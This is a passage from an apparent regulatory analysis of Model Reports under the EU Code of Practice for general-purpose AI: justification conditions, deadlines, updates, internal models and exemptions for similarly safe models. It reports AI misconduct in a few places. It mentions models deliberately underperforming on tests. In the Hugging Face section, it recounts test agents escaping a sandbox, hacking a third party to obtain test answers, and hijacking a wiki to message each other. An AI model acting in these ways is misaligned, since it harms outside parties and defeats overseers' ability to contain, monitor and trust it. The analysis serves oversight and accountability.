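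### Conditions that would overturn the justification

Each premise suggests conditions that the company should list. In the example, they might include:

- new tools raise the model's score on the hacking test by more than six points;
- a jailbreak gets past the filters and staff cannot block it within three days;
- researchers show that the model deliberately underperformed in the tests;
- someone steals the model's weights.

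The company and the AI Office could both recognise these events if they happened. A condition such as "a material change in the threat environment" is much less useful, because the company could always deny that a change was material. Companies have an incentive to write vague conditions, since they must update the report when one comes true. But the requirement covers all "reasonably foreseeable" conditions, so a company that relied on a single filter and didn't mention jailbreaks would clearly not meet it.

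According to Martino Lena, OpenAI also said that it would not accept any further loss in its ability to monitor Astra's reasoning. This could serve as a condition in a Model Report if the company specified how it measures that ability and what result would count as a further loss.

### How the company decided

The account of the decision must also cover the influence of external actors other than evaluators, including governments. A company that delayed its launch at a government's request would therefore have to say so. The code does not list what else belongs in the account. It doesn't expressly require the company to say who made the decision, who objected, or whether managers considered a delay.

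Commitment 8 gives the AI Office a basis for asking whether executives disagreed about a launch. The European Commission's study of this Commitment distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing how the company handles risk, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. A company can meet the Measure on responsibilities by, among other things, assigning the monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. If the head of product overruled that executive's objection to the launch, the AI Office would surely want to know. A description of "how the decision to proceed" came about would be misleading if it left out the objection.

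Stelling and colleagues found that published frameworks were generally unclear about who had the final say or could veto a decision. Of the 12 companies they studied, only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to a dedicated executive risk officer. The confidential Model Reports may be more specific, but the wording of Measure 7.2 does not guarantee it.

### The criticism that companies set their own criteria

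Martino Lena argued in November 2026 that the AI Office is enforcing rules whose key terms the companies partly define themselves. The code requires companies to justify their criteria for acceptable risk but leaves them room to decide what counts as an adequate justification. This discretion adds to the problem of undisclosed choices, such as when to stop testing. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) similarly warn in *Regulating AI Agents* that companies' wide discretion, together with industry's role in writing standards, could weaken the limits on AI systems that act with little human supervision.

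The published frameworks partly support this criticism. Stelling and colleagues scored them against 65 criteria, and every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. The study applied a demanding standard, drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. It covered public documents, and signatories may have given the AI Office more precise versions.

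The code limits companies' discretion. A tier defined only as "severe" would breach Measure 4.1, which requires tiers to be measurable. Tiers must also be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The AI Office can therefore reject a tier that is set too high, even if the company followed its own Framework. Measure 7.2 requires the company to defend its conclusion about the particular model in detail. The AI Office can also request the company's records of key decisions under Measure 10.1. Mätzler reports that the Office's first requests for information included additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk.

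Two parts of the criticism are still valid. The first is that there is no common level of acceptable risk. If one company sets its tier at 30% on a hacking test and another sets it at 60% on a similar test, both may have plausible justifications. The AI Office can challenge either one, but with no official figure to cite, it would have to show that the less cautious tier is unsuitable, which is difficult when experts disagree.

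Choices about testing can also influence the result without appearing in the report. Suppose a model's true success rate is 42%, the ceiling is 40%, and only the score counts. In a test with a fixed length of 500 tasks, the model would score 40% or less about one time in five. If staff instead checked the score after every 100 tasks and stopped as soon as it was 40% or less, the model would pass slightly more than half the time. The company could report every result truthfully in both cases, and a reader who saw only the final score and the number of tasks could not tell whether the length had been fixed in advance.

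The AI Office would need a reason to request the records of the decision to stop testing. A tip from an employee could provide one, and the AI Office has launched a tool for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler. It would be simpler for companies to fix the number of tasks before testing begins and to state both the planned and actual numbers in the Model Report. The AI Office could request this under the existing code, since a justification that depends on a score can hardly be "detailed" if it omits how the company decided it had tested enough.

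## When a report is due and when it must be updated

The AI Office may first see a company's justification on the day the model goes on the market. Measure 7.7 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets these time limits:

- **New model:** the company must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market.
- **Updated report:** the AI Office must get access within five business days after the company confirms the update, which means after the update has all the internal approvals it needs.
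- **Permitted delay:** the company may deliver a report or an update up to 15 business days late, but only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay.

### What counts as placing on the market

A company places a model on the market when it first makes it available in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples, such as offering the model through a chatbot, as a download, through an interface for other software, or as a copy on a customer's own computers. If a company gives a few European customers early access in January and launches publicly in March, its report is therefore probably due in January. If it launches in the US first, the report isn't due until the model is available in the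 EU.

The AI Office should learn of the model much earlier, because the two-week period for notifying the Commission can start before training does. The Commission expects companies to estimate, before the main training run begins, how much computing power they will use, and to notify it if the estimate passes the threshold for systemic risk. The notification must include the estimate and the method behind it, but it doesn't have to include test results, since there is no trained model to test yet.

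### Three weeks without the test results

An interim report needs to contain only the reasons for proceeding (Measure 7.2) and any changes to the risk landscape (Measure 7.5). For up to three weeks, the AI Office may therefore have the company's reasons without the test results, the descriptions of methods, the sample outputs or the outside evaluators' reports.

Suppose the interim report gives a score of 38% on a hacking test, just below the company's ceiling of 40%. The AI Office can check whether the safety margin makes sense, but not whether the testers gave the model good tools or whether a broken script made the model look weaker than it is.

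Even with the delay, the company must finish the full risk assessment, including the tests, before the launch, so the results already exist and the AI Office can ask for them. According to an analysis summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026), Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Office demand Model Reports. The newsletter also cites the Office's account of its approach, which is to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use formal powers if these prove insufficient.

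For a model that runs only on the company's servers, the delay does limited harm because the company can still restrict the model if the full report reveals a problem. The delay matters far more when the company publishes the model's weights, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded. Measure 7.7 makes no exception for such releases.

It is also unclear how a company can find out whether the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The European Commission promised to assume good faith if signatories did not fully implement the code right after signing, but only for the year up to 2 August 2026. A company that wants to use the delay in 2027 would be wise to ask the AI Office before its launch.

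### What triggers an update

Under Measure 7.6, a company must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for calling the risks acceptable. The code gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions that the company itself listed as overturning the justification has come true.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances (what its tools and setting allow it to do) have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
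- People use the model in materially different ways, or companies build it into different products, or either change is on the way.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate, for instance because they undermine the external validity of the tests or materially improve the state of the art in testing.

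The example about incidents includes near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Hennis (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the AI Act never mentions the term "near miss". Because a "similar model" can also belong to a competitor, a literal reading of the example could oblige several companies to update their reports after another company's near miss. A more sensible reading is that each company must ask whether the event weakens its own justification, and update its report if it does.

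To update a report, the company must repeat the full risk assessment and then revise everything the report covers. It must also add a changelog with a version number, the date, and an explanation of what changed and why.

The company should finish this work in a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds, but the code sets no fixed deadline. The five business days start only when the company confirms the result. If its executives take a month to approve an update, the company has not missed the five-day limit, though the AI Office could object that a month was unreasonable. Serious incident reports are due within 2 to 15 days, so the AI Office may hear about an incident weeks before it learns what the incident means for the risk assessment.

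A stricter rule applies when a company's deliberate change to the model triggers an update. The company must then finish both the assessment and the updated report before it releases the change.

For its most capable models on the market, a company must also send an updated report at least every six months, even if nothing has undermined the justification. It is exempt in three cases:

- the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report or update;
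- the company will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk the company has identified.

As written, even a small change ends the exemption for unchanged models, because the exemption does not use the word "material", which most of the triggers above use to describe changes.

### A model released on 1 March 2027

The following timeline is for an invented company that uses the full delay at launch. Its model scores 24% on the hacking test, and its ceiling is 40%. In June, the company adds tools that let the model browse the web and run code for hours.

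| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the AI Office has |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 26 February | The company finishes its full risk assessment | The notification and the Framework |
| Monday 1 March | The model goes on the EU market and the company sends an interim report | The justification and any changes to the risk landscape |
| Monday 22 March | Last day for the full report | The test results, methods, samples and any evaluator reports as well |
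| Thursday 10 June | The company finishes assessing the new tools and confirms the updated report | Still the March report |
| Tuesday 15 June | The company releases the new tools | Possibly still the March report |
| Thursday 17 June | Last day for the updated report | The June report, with its changelog |
| Friday 17 December | The six-monthly update is due, unless an exemption applies | The December report |

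With the new tools, the model scores 30%. This is still below the ceiling, but the March justification relied on a score of 24% and on a model that could not browse the web. A useful changelog entry would give both scores, name the tools and explain why the safety margin is still large enough.

The updated report must reach the AI Office two days after the tools become available. If the company could use the 15-day delay again, the deadline would move to 8 July. Measure 7.7 allows the delay for updates as well as for new reports, but only "to facilitate the placing on the market of a model". This model has been on the market since March, so the AI Office could reasonably refuse the delay.

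The December date depends on when the six months start, which the code does not specify. It seems natural to count from the last report or update, since the exemption for unchanged models uses that same point. Without the June update, the next report would be due on 22 September, six months after the full report, or on 1 September if the AI Office counted from the launch. A careful company would choose the earlier date.

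### Small changes, better tests and a successor on the way

Suppose the company retrains the model slightly every month from July to November, and each change adds two percentage points to the hacking score. On a test of 500 tasks, a rise of two points is hard to distinguish from chance. Staff who compare each version only with the previous one might conclude every time that nothing material has changed, while the score climbs from 30% to the ceiling of 40%.

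The company should compare each version with the one in the June report, because the justification depends on the June version's results. It would then have to update the report well before November, once the rise from 30% was large enough to matter. If it didn't, the routine update in December would reveal the problem, but only the company's most capable models get routine updates.

If the company sold the November version under a new name, it would owe an update instead of a new report, because the Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same main training run as one model, whatever the provider calls it. The assessment would still have to come before the release.

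Better tests can also undermine a report about a model that has not changed. Suppose the company makes no changes after June, but in September researchers publish software that raises the scores of comparable models on similar tasks by 15 points. The company's model, which scored 30%, might score 45% with this software, which is above the company's ceiling. The company should quickly rerun the test with the new software. If the new score is 33%, the justification still holds and an update is arguably unnecessary. If it is 45%, the company must update the report and also restrict the model or strengthen its safeguards.

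A company that avoids rerunning the test so that it won't learn the result still has a duty to update its report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification has been undermined. A 15-point rise in similar models is a strong reason to believe this. Companies might object that testing methods improve constantly and nobody can redo an assessment every week. The safety margin reduces this burden, because a company that has already allowed six points for better tools doesn't need a new report for an improvement worth three.

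In the last case, a successor is due on 7 January 2028, three weeks after the December deadline. The company may skip the six-monthly update, so its staff don't have to reassess an old model while they are testing a new one. But the exemption depends on the company expecting to release the new model in less than a month. If the launch slips to late February, the company should send the overdue update promptly, although the code has no explicit rule for this.

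The exemption is also limited to the routine update. If someone finds a serious jailbreak in December, the company must still revise the old model's report, because customers will keep using that model after its successor is released.

### Models used only inside the company

The deadline depends on when a company places the model on the market, so the company can use the model internally for months before it has to send a report. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). A model used only internally may be more capable than anything the public can use, and it may have fewer safeguards.

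The duty to manage risks starts earlier than the duty to report on them. In the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle begins with the main training run, and its provider must assess and reduce systemic risk continuously from then on. So the tests should exist, but the AI Office has no automatic right to see them yet. It has to make do with three other sources:

- the early notification, which covers computing power;
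- informal contact during training, which the Commission encourages;
- the reports on the company's released models, which must outline how more advanced ones may differ.

When the company releases the model, its report must also cover this period of internal use. If it never releases the model, it may never have to file a report.

### The Hugging Face incident and the legal debate

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 that drew attention to this gap. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that agents built on two of its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking abilities in an isolated environment with the usual safety filters switched off. The agents got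 out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test.

One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public. If it was on the EU market, the incident was a clear reason to update its Model Report. The other model was unreleased, so it may have had no report to update. Companies with similar models also had reason to re-examine their own justifications. Whether anyone updated a report is not public.

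OpenAI did inform the AI Office of the incident, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026). The article argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. Incident reports fill only part of the gap, because each explains one event after it has happened. A Model Report would have given the AI Office the unreleased model's test results and a description of its safeguards before the incident.

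Outsiders also can't tell whether companies report on time. Separately, in the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki and used it to message each other. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

The legal debate is about whether the AI Act covers unreleased models. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a closed test. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use, including such testing, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act,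 replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the Act can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

The Commission's guidelines support a fairly broad reading of "placed on the market". A model counts if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that handles a company's customer complaints could meet this description. A hacking test fits it much less naturally. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's commentary, notes that the Commission promised to clarify providers' duties during development, but that the guidelines contain no significant explanation of them.

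Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, goes further than the guidelines, arguing that internal use brings a model under the Act unless the company developed and uses it solely for scientific research. Improving the company's next product would not qualify. The Act covers AI systems that a company supplies "for own use in the Union". It does not use this phrase for models, but a model that does useful work inside a company is normally part of a system, with tools and permissions. Under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

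This argument is persuasive for models that staff in the EU use every day, but it relies on a recital, which can help interpret a law but cannot create duties on its own. It also does not settle the Hugging Face case, because Pistillo accepts that testing before any deployment, internal or external, is generally outside the Act. The Act could therefore cover a model that employees in Paris were already using for their work, but not the same model if OpenAI had only been testing it.

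Arnold and Llerena, writing mainly about US law, want transparency rules to cover the most capable nonpublic models. They favour periodic reports, which would also remove the incentive to rush assessments before a launch. The code's existing six-monthly cycle could serve as a template. Companies could fairly object that a full report on an unfinished model would soon be out of date and would contain some of their most valuable secrets. A short summary of the strongest internal model's test results, uses and safeguards would avoid most of the problem of outdated information, and the AI Office's confidentiality rules would reduce the risk of exposing secrets.

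The code could not add a duty to report on models used only internally, because the Commission describes the code as a way of meeting obligations under the Act, without extending them. Making such reports compulsory would probably require a change to the Act, unless the Commission or the courts decide that internal use counts as placing a model on the market.

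## Reduced reporting for similarly safe models and smaller companies

Every model with systemic risk needs a Model Report when it goes on the EU market, but the requirements are lighter for some models and companies. The largest reductions are for a "similarly safe or safer model", one no riskier than an earlier "safe reference model". Appendix 2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines both terms. The reasoning is that if a company has shown that a model with strong hacking skills poses an acceptable risk, a weaker model probably does too. Outside evaluators can then spend their time on models that might be dangerous in new ways.

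### Choosing a reference model

A model can serve as the reference for a particular systemic risk if it meets three conditions:

- **History.** Either it was on the market before 10 July 2025, when the code came out, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
- **Visibility.** The company knows enough about the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies, affordances and safeguards. Companies may assume this for their own models. They may also assume it for someone else's model if they have everything they would need for a full risk assessment, including the weights.
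- **No warning signs.** There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

### Comparing the new model with it

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

- **No new route to harm.** After identifying the new model's risks, the company does not reasonably foresee any "materially different" risk scenario.
- **No higher scores.** On the relevant benchmarks, all the new model's scores are lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The company may disregard a minor increase in capabilities that causes no material increase in risk.
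- **No other difference that matters.** The company knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The benchmarks can be "light-weight", so they may be quick and cheap to run, but they must be state-of-the-art. Companies must also run them under Measure 3.2, which requires them to meet the code's standards for rigour and elicitation. A company therefore can't pass by giving the new model poor tools or counting its refusals as failures.

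Companies must also include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, for instance when they know little about the reference model or when the measurements may contain errors. This seems to conflict with the tolerance for slightly higher scores. The two rules are compatible if the tolerance covers only trivial differences and the test is precise enough to detect larger ones. On a test of 40 tasks, chance could plausibly explain a rise from 10 solved tasks to 17, but a margin of error that wide is too large to count as trivial. Even on a test of 500 tasks, two equally good models that solve about a quarter of them could score five percentage points apart.

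According to the glossary, these comparisons are between individual versions of a model. If a company sells its model with and without web browsing, it must compare each version with the reference model. If only the version without browsing qualifies, the company must still meet the full requirements for the other.

### What falls away and what stays

| Duty | Must the model be similarly safe for every risk to be exempt? |
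|---|---|
| Tests by independent external evaluators (Appendix 3.5) | No, only for the risk concerned |
| Free access for external evaluators after release (Measure 3.5) | No, only for the risk concerned |
| Six-monthly update of the Model Report (Measure 7.6) | Yes, for every risk the company has identified |
| Public summary of the Model Report (Measure 10.2) | Not specified |

The company must still submit its Model Report by the usual deadline. In it, the company must justify using the exemption by showing how the reference model and the new model meet their conditions. It must also report its test results, methods, samples and reasons for proceeding. After release, it must monitor the model, report serious incidents, and update the report if something undermines its justification.

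Companies judge the status separately for each risk, so a model can qualify for one risk and not for another. For example, a new model might be much better at programming than its predecessor but no better at biology. The company may be able to skip outside tests for biological risk, but it needs outside specialists to test the model's hacking skills. If this is one of its most capable models, the company must also provide updates every six months that cover the whole report, including biology.

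The sensible reading is that a company can skip the public summary only if its model qualifies as similarly safe for every risk. Otherwise, a company whose model was similarly safe only for harmful manipulation would not have to publish anything about the model's hacking skills.

It is less clear how far a company can cut its own tests. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) suggested in its August version that companies could run lighter evaluations, monitor less after release and simplify their reports, though METR offered this as example wording, not a recommendation. Appendix 2.2 gives this some support by mentioning "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the risk assessment, and companies never have to repeat earlier work that still applies. But the rules on internal testing have no exception for similarly safe models, so a company that ran only light benchmarks would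 have to explain why its older results still cover everything else.

At least one signatory has planned for the exemption. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), announced on 28 May, cites Appendix 2.2 as a ground for not updating a Model Report after six months. It does not mention that the model must qualify for every identified risk. It also exempts models whose capabilities have not "materially" changed, which is looser than the code's exemption for unchanged models. The full Framework, which the AI Office receives, may be more precise than this public summary.

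It is not publicly known whether any company has used the exemption in a Model Report. A missing public summary would not show whether a company had used it, because companies only have to publish a summary if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### When a reference model loses its status

Suppose that in May 2027 criminals use a company's reference model to break into several hospitals, and the investigation shows that its safeguards were much weaker than the company had thought. There are now reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable, so it can no longer serve as a reference for cyber offence. The company had relied on it to skip outside tests of a newer model. It has six months to do one of two things:

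- find another safe reference model against which the newer model qualifies;
- treat the newer model as subject to all the code's requirements, and complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped or reduced.

Six months is ample time, since a public call for evaluators and the tests can take about eight weeks. However, it applies only to the duties that the company had skipped. The glossary defines "similar models" to include reference models and the models compared with them, and the code lists a serious incident involving a similar model as one example of a reason to update a report. The company must therefore reconsider the newer model's report within a reasonable time. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, without waiting for the six months to end.

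### A chain of small steps

Could a company use the exemption repeatedly while its models slowly became more dangerous? Suppose external evaluators test Model 1, which scores 24% on a hacking benchmark of 500 tasks. The company then releases 16 more models, each scoring one percentage point higher than the last. It compares each new model only with the previous one, treats the extra point as a minor increase, and skips the external tests. The last model scores 40%, the score at which the company's Framework starts to require stronger safeguards.

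| Model | Score | Rise since the previous model | Rise since Model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 7 | 30% | 1 point | 6 points |
| 16 | 39% | 1 point | 15 points |
| 17 | 40% | 1 point | 16 points |

Each model solves only five more tasks than the one before, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. By Model 7, the rise since Model 1 is statistically significant. Model 16 solves 75 more tasks than Model 1, the only model that outsiders have tested.

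The chain can't continue past Model 16 without stronger safeguards, because similarly safe models still have to meet the company's criteria for acceptable risk. But the company would already have avoided outside tests of 15 models' hacking skills.

The safety margin makes the chain harder to defend. If six models were equally good, their scores would come out in rising order by chance only once in 720 times, so after several releases the company could no longer attribute the increase to measurement error. But it could concede that each model is slightly better and still argue that a one-point gain makes no material difference to the risk. The conditions in Appendix 2.2 do not clearly rule this out, because they compare the new model only with its reference.

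The history condition in Appendix 2.1 is a better obstacle. To become a reference, Model 2 must have completed "the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". The company could argue that Model 2 has done so, because the rule on outside tests is part of that process and contains its own exception. It could add that models from before July 2025 can be references without any outside tests. But Appendix 2.2 describes the skipped tests as exempted parts of the full process, which suggests that Model 2 has not completed it. If it has not, Model 3 needs a different reference, most obviously Model 1.

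The second reading is more convincing. The European Commission's study of Commitment 8 takes into account *effet utile*, a principle of EU law that favours interpretations that give a rule practical effect. This principle counts against letting a series of ordinary releases gradually weaken the duty to bring in external evaluators. If every model had to be compared with Model 1, the company would soon have to call a rise of five or ten points minor.

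There appears to be no official guidance on Appendix 2 as of early December 2026. The AI Office could close the gap by stating that a model that relied on the exemption can't serve as a reference for the same risk.

A fixed threshold would also prevent the problem, because the tenth model in a chain would be held to the same limit as the first. METR does this in a separate template for developers behind the frontier, which allows the lighter measures only for models below set thresholds, such as the level of the most advanced models of early 2024. But someone would have to decide when to raise the threshold, since almost no new models would eventually qualify if it never changed.

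### Smaller models, new tools and other people's models

Companies often make a small, cheap model by training it on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. The small model will usually score lower on every benchmark, but it can still be more useful to an attacker because each attempt costs less. If attempts are independent and the large model succeeds in 10% of them at €10 each, an attacker with €100 gets ten attempts and a 65% chance of at least one success. If the small model succeeds in 6% of attempts at €1 each, the same attacker gets 100 attempts and a chance of more than 99%. The code lists scalability among the sources of systemic risk, so the company would have to consider this difference. It would also have to check that the small model had learned the large one's refusals along with its skills.

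A new tool can cause a similar problem. Suppose a cheaper model scores 20% without tools, below the reference model's 24%, but 31% with a new tool that lets it run code for hours. The company can't rely on the 20%, because the elicitation standard requires it to test the model with the tools it plans to offer. At 31%, the model fails the benchmark condition, and the tool may also make new risk scenarios possible. A tool that only reads a user's calendar might not change the scores or the risk scenarios, but the company should still explain why the tool doesn't matter.

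Unlike newer models, those from before 10 July 2025 can qualify as reference models without a full risk assessment or a Model Report. The chairs' statement in *AI Act Documents* named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as advanced models on the EU market at the time. Each could be a reference model if nothing suggests that its risks are unacceptable. This exemption has no end date, but it becomes less useful as new models become more advanced.

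The cut-off also leaves a small gap. A model released on 20 July 2025, for example, came too late for the exemption, but its developer has until August 2027 to comply with the Act. The model can't be a reference until the developer completes the assessment and files a report.

If testers gave the reference model basic tools in 2025 and the new model gets better ones, the comparison makes the new model look relatively more dangerous than it is. The company can retest the old model with the new tools, but this may show that the old model was more dangerous than the original tests suggested. The higher score would make the comparison more favourable to the new model, but the company can't use it without asking whether the old model's risks are still acceptable.

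Another company's open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, is harder to use for the comparison because the weights alone don't provide everything needed for a full risk assessment, such as details of the training data. The company making the comparison would have to show that it knows enough about the model, and allow a wider margin for what it doesn't know. If the model came out after the code, the company must also establish that the AI Office has received a Model Report for it, and may have to ask the developer. Published scores are a poor basis for the comparison because companies use different methods and baselines for biological risk, as GovAI found. The company should instead download the weights and run the same tests on both models.

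Under Commitment 6, on security, companies don't have to protect a model against theft if its capabilities are inferior to those of a model whose weights are freely available. This is consistent with the argument that a model adds no danger if criminals can already download a better one. Appendix 2 is stricter because the reference model has to be safe as well as available. If the reference model posed an unacceptable risk, being slightly less dangerous would be little evidence that a company's own model was safe.

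### Smaller companies

The other main reduction lets smaller companies give less detail in their Model Reports, "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints". It applies to small and medium-sized enterprises, which in EU law generally have fewer than 250 employees, and to small mid-caps, the next size up.

These companies still have to cover every item. A firm with 40 employees could describe the tasks in a hacking test in one paragraph instead of three pages. Leaving out the score or the number of attempts would be much harder to justify, because the firm already has those figures and can copy them in minutes. The minimum of five random samples per evaluation probably still applies too, since it sets a quantity rather than a level of detail.

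One of the code's recitals says that smaller companies may be exempt from some reporting commitments, but Commitment 7 contains no such exemption. This makes sense because a model that helps people make a pathogen is equally dangerous whether its developer has 40 employees or 4,000. But reporting is a greater burden for smaller companies. A report that takes one person a year to write would occupy 2.5% of the smaller firm's staff and 0.025% of the larger one's, and the smaller firm may need that person to run the tests.

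Smaller companies can also ask the AI Office for help with giving outside evaluators access after release. They can organise responsibility for risk more simply, for example by assigning oversight mainly to one member of the supervisory board instead of a committee.

### Proportionate detail and shared reports

The detail in a report should be proportionate to the systemic risk, whatever the company's size. This principle comes from Article 56 of the AI Act, and the code repeats it in its recitals. A company whose model is close to its limit for cyber offence should therefore write much more about hacking than one whose model fails even the easiest hacking tasks. The recitals apply the same principle to testing. Companies will often need state-of-the-art methods, but a simpler method is enough if it can "conclusively" rule out the risk.

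A company can't use proportionality to drop an item from the required contents, because the principle appears in a recital, which only helps interpret the Measures. The company also needs evidence that a risk is low before it can write less about that risk. Even a short entry should include that evidence, such as the test the model failed and the elicitation used to get that result.

Companies may submit one report for several models, but only if the AI Office could not understand the risk assessment or safeguards for one model without referring to the others. A large model and its distilled version could meet this condition if they share filters and the company uses one as the reference for the other. Unrelated models launched on the same day don't qualify. A joint report should give separate results for each model so the reader can tell which one a score describes. If the second model launches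 months later, the company must finish that model's part of the report by its launch.

Finally, a company can refer to information it has already sent to the AI Office instead of repeating it. This suits material that rarely changes, such as the definitions of its risk tiers. A report on a similarly safe model could also refer to much of the reference model's report. The references should include version numbers and dates, because companies revise these documents and the AI Office might otherwise consult the wrong test results.

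## How the required detail changed between the drafts

The lighter rules for models that resemble earlier ones began as a sentence in a recital of the first draft. Most other parts of the Model Report changed at least as much before the final text. Some gaps in today's code, such as the lack of an express rule on error margins, exist because the drafters removed earlier requirements.

Independent chairs and vice-chairs, whom the AI Office selected, led the drafting throughout. They published three drafts and invited comments on each:

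- **First draft.** The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) came out on 14 November 2024. Stakeholders had two weeks to comment and sent 354 replies.
- **Second draft.** The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) followed on 19 December. Comments closed on 15 January 2025, with 336 replies.
- **Third draft.** The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) came out on 11 March, and comments closed on 30 March. The drafters had planned to publish it about three weeks earlier, in the week of 17 February, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

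The final text followed on 10 July 2025.

### The four texts side by side

In March 2025, the drafters split the code into a short list of Commitments and separate documents containing the Measures. The March column below covers the Commitments, which leave many details to the Measures.

| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 (Commitments) | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Name of the report** | Safety and Security Report | Safety and Security Model Report | Unchanged | Unchanged |
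| **Models covered** | All models with systemic risk that the company develops | Those it places on the EU market | Those it makes available on the market | Those it places on the market |
| **Evaluation results** | Results before and after mitigations, with uncertainty, in an "easily comparable format" | Results from the whole lifecycle, with uncertainty and any departures from rigour | Results of risk assessment and mitigation | "All results" relevant to the risks, with five descriptions of the methods |
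| **Samples** | No requirement | No requirement | Not mentioned | At least five random samples per relevant evaluation, and more on request |
| **Elicitation** | "Best-in-class" | State of the art, with an effort target | Not mentioned | State of the art, and described in the report |
| **External evaluators** | "Sufficient" expert testing before deployment | Any reports from outside assessors, and their influence on the decision | Outside risk assessment, unless the model is "sufficiently safe" | Outside tests, with two exceptions; available reports, access and influence on the decision |
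| **Level of detail** | Enough for "independent assessment of the methods", in proportion to severity | Enough for the AI Office to assess the methods, in proportion to the risk tier | Not mentioned | In proportion to the risk; smaller companies may give less |
| **Updates** | At least every six months | New risk assessment at least every six months | Assessment "at appropriate points" | When something undermines the justification; also every six months for the most capable models, with exemptions |
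| **Exemptions** | Less thorough evaluation of very similar models | The same, with a definition of "similar models" | "Safe originator models" | "Similarly safe or safer models" |
| **Public version** | The report, with redactions | The report, with redactions | Relevant information, where necessary | A summary, where necessary |

The rows on samples and methods show the largest gains in detail. The rows on updates and publication show the largest losses.

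Neither of the 2024 drafts required samples. The closest provision in the December draft let companies share some test inputs and outputs with others who work on safety, where appropriate. The Commitments in the third draft, from March 2025, do not mention samples either, so the figure of five was added either in that draft's Measures or in the final round. The final text gives no reason for choosing five, and it lacks the boxes that the drafters used in the second draft to explain their changes.

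### The rise and fall of performance indicators

The drafters originally planned to measure compliance with key performance indicators (KPIs). The first draft announced them, and the second contained a trial set, mostly percentages with a target. The commitment on collecting evidence about risks had 16 of them. These would have affected evaluations most:

| What the company would have measured | Target |
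|---|---|
| Evaluations for the highest risk tier that are state of the art | 80% |
| Evaluations with high internal and external validity | 75% |
| Evaluations for the highest risk tier that someone has reproduced | 50% |
| Evaluations that report their uncertainty | 100% |
| Evaluations that other researchers can easily run ("fully portable") | 25%, or 0% for small companies |
| Hours spent on elicitation for the highest risk tiers, relative to the largest internal non-safety project | 75% |
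| Evaluations for the highest risk tier that the company reruns every six months | 100% |

In December, the drafters called these indicators preliminary and asked for comments on them, but still expected the final code to contain more detailed ones. By March they had dropped them all, writing that the third draft "does not include KPIs and instead sharpened the reporting Commitments". They gave no reason in that passage. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) gives a more general explanation, reporting that the chairs stressed the need to balance clear commitments with flexibility as the technology evolves.

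Several of the indicators would have worked badly. A company that reported 20 evaluations, 14 of them with high validity, would have scored 70% and missed the 75% target. It could have passed with 78% by leaving out two of the weak evaluations, which would have given the AI Office less evidence. The company would also have been the first to judge which evaluations were valid.

The target for elicitation measured effort instead of quality. If a company's largest project took 20,000 engineering hours, it would have needed to spend 15,000 on elicitation. If it automated the work and got equally good results in 3,000 hours, it would have scored only 15%.

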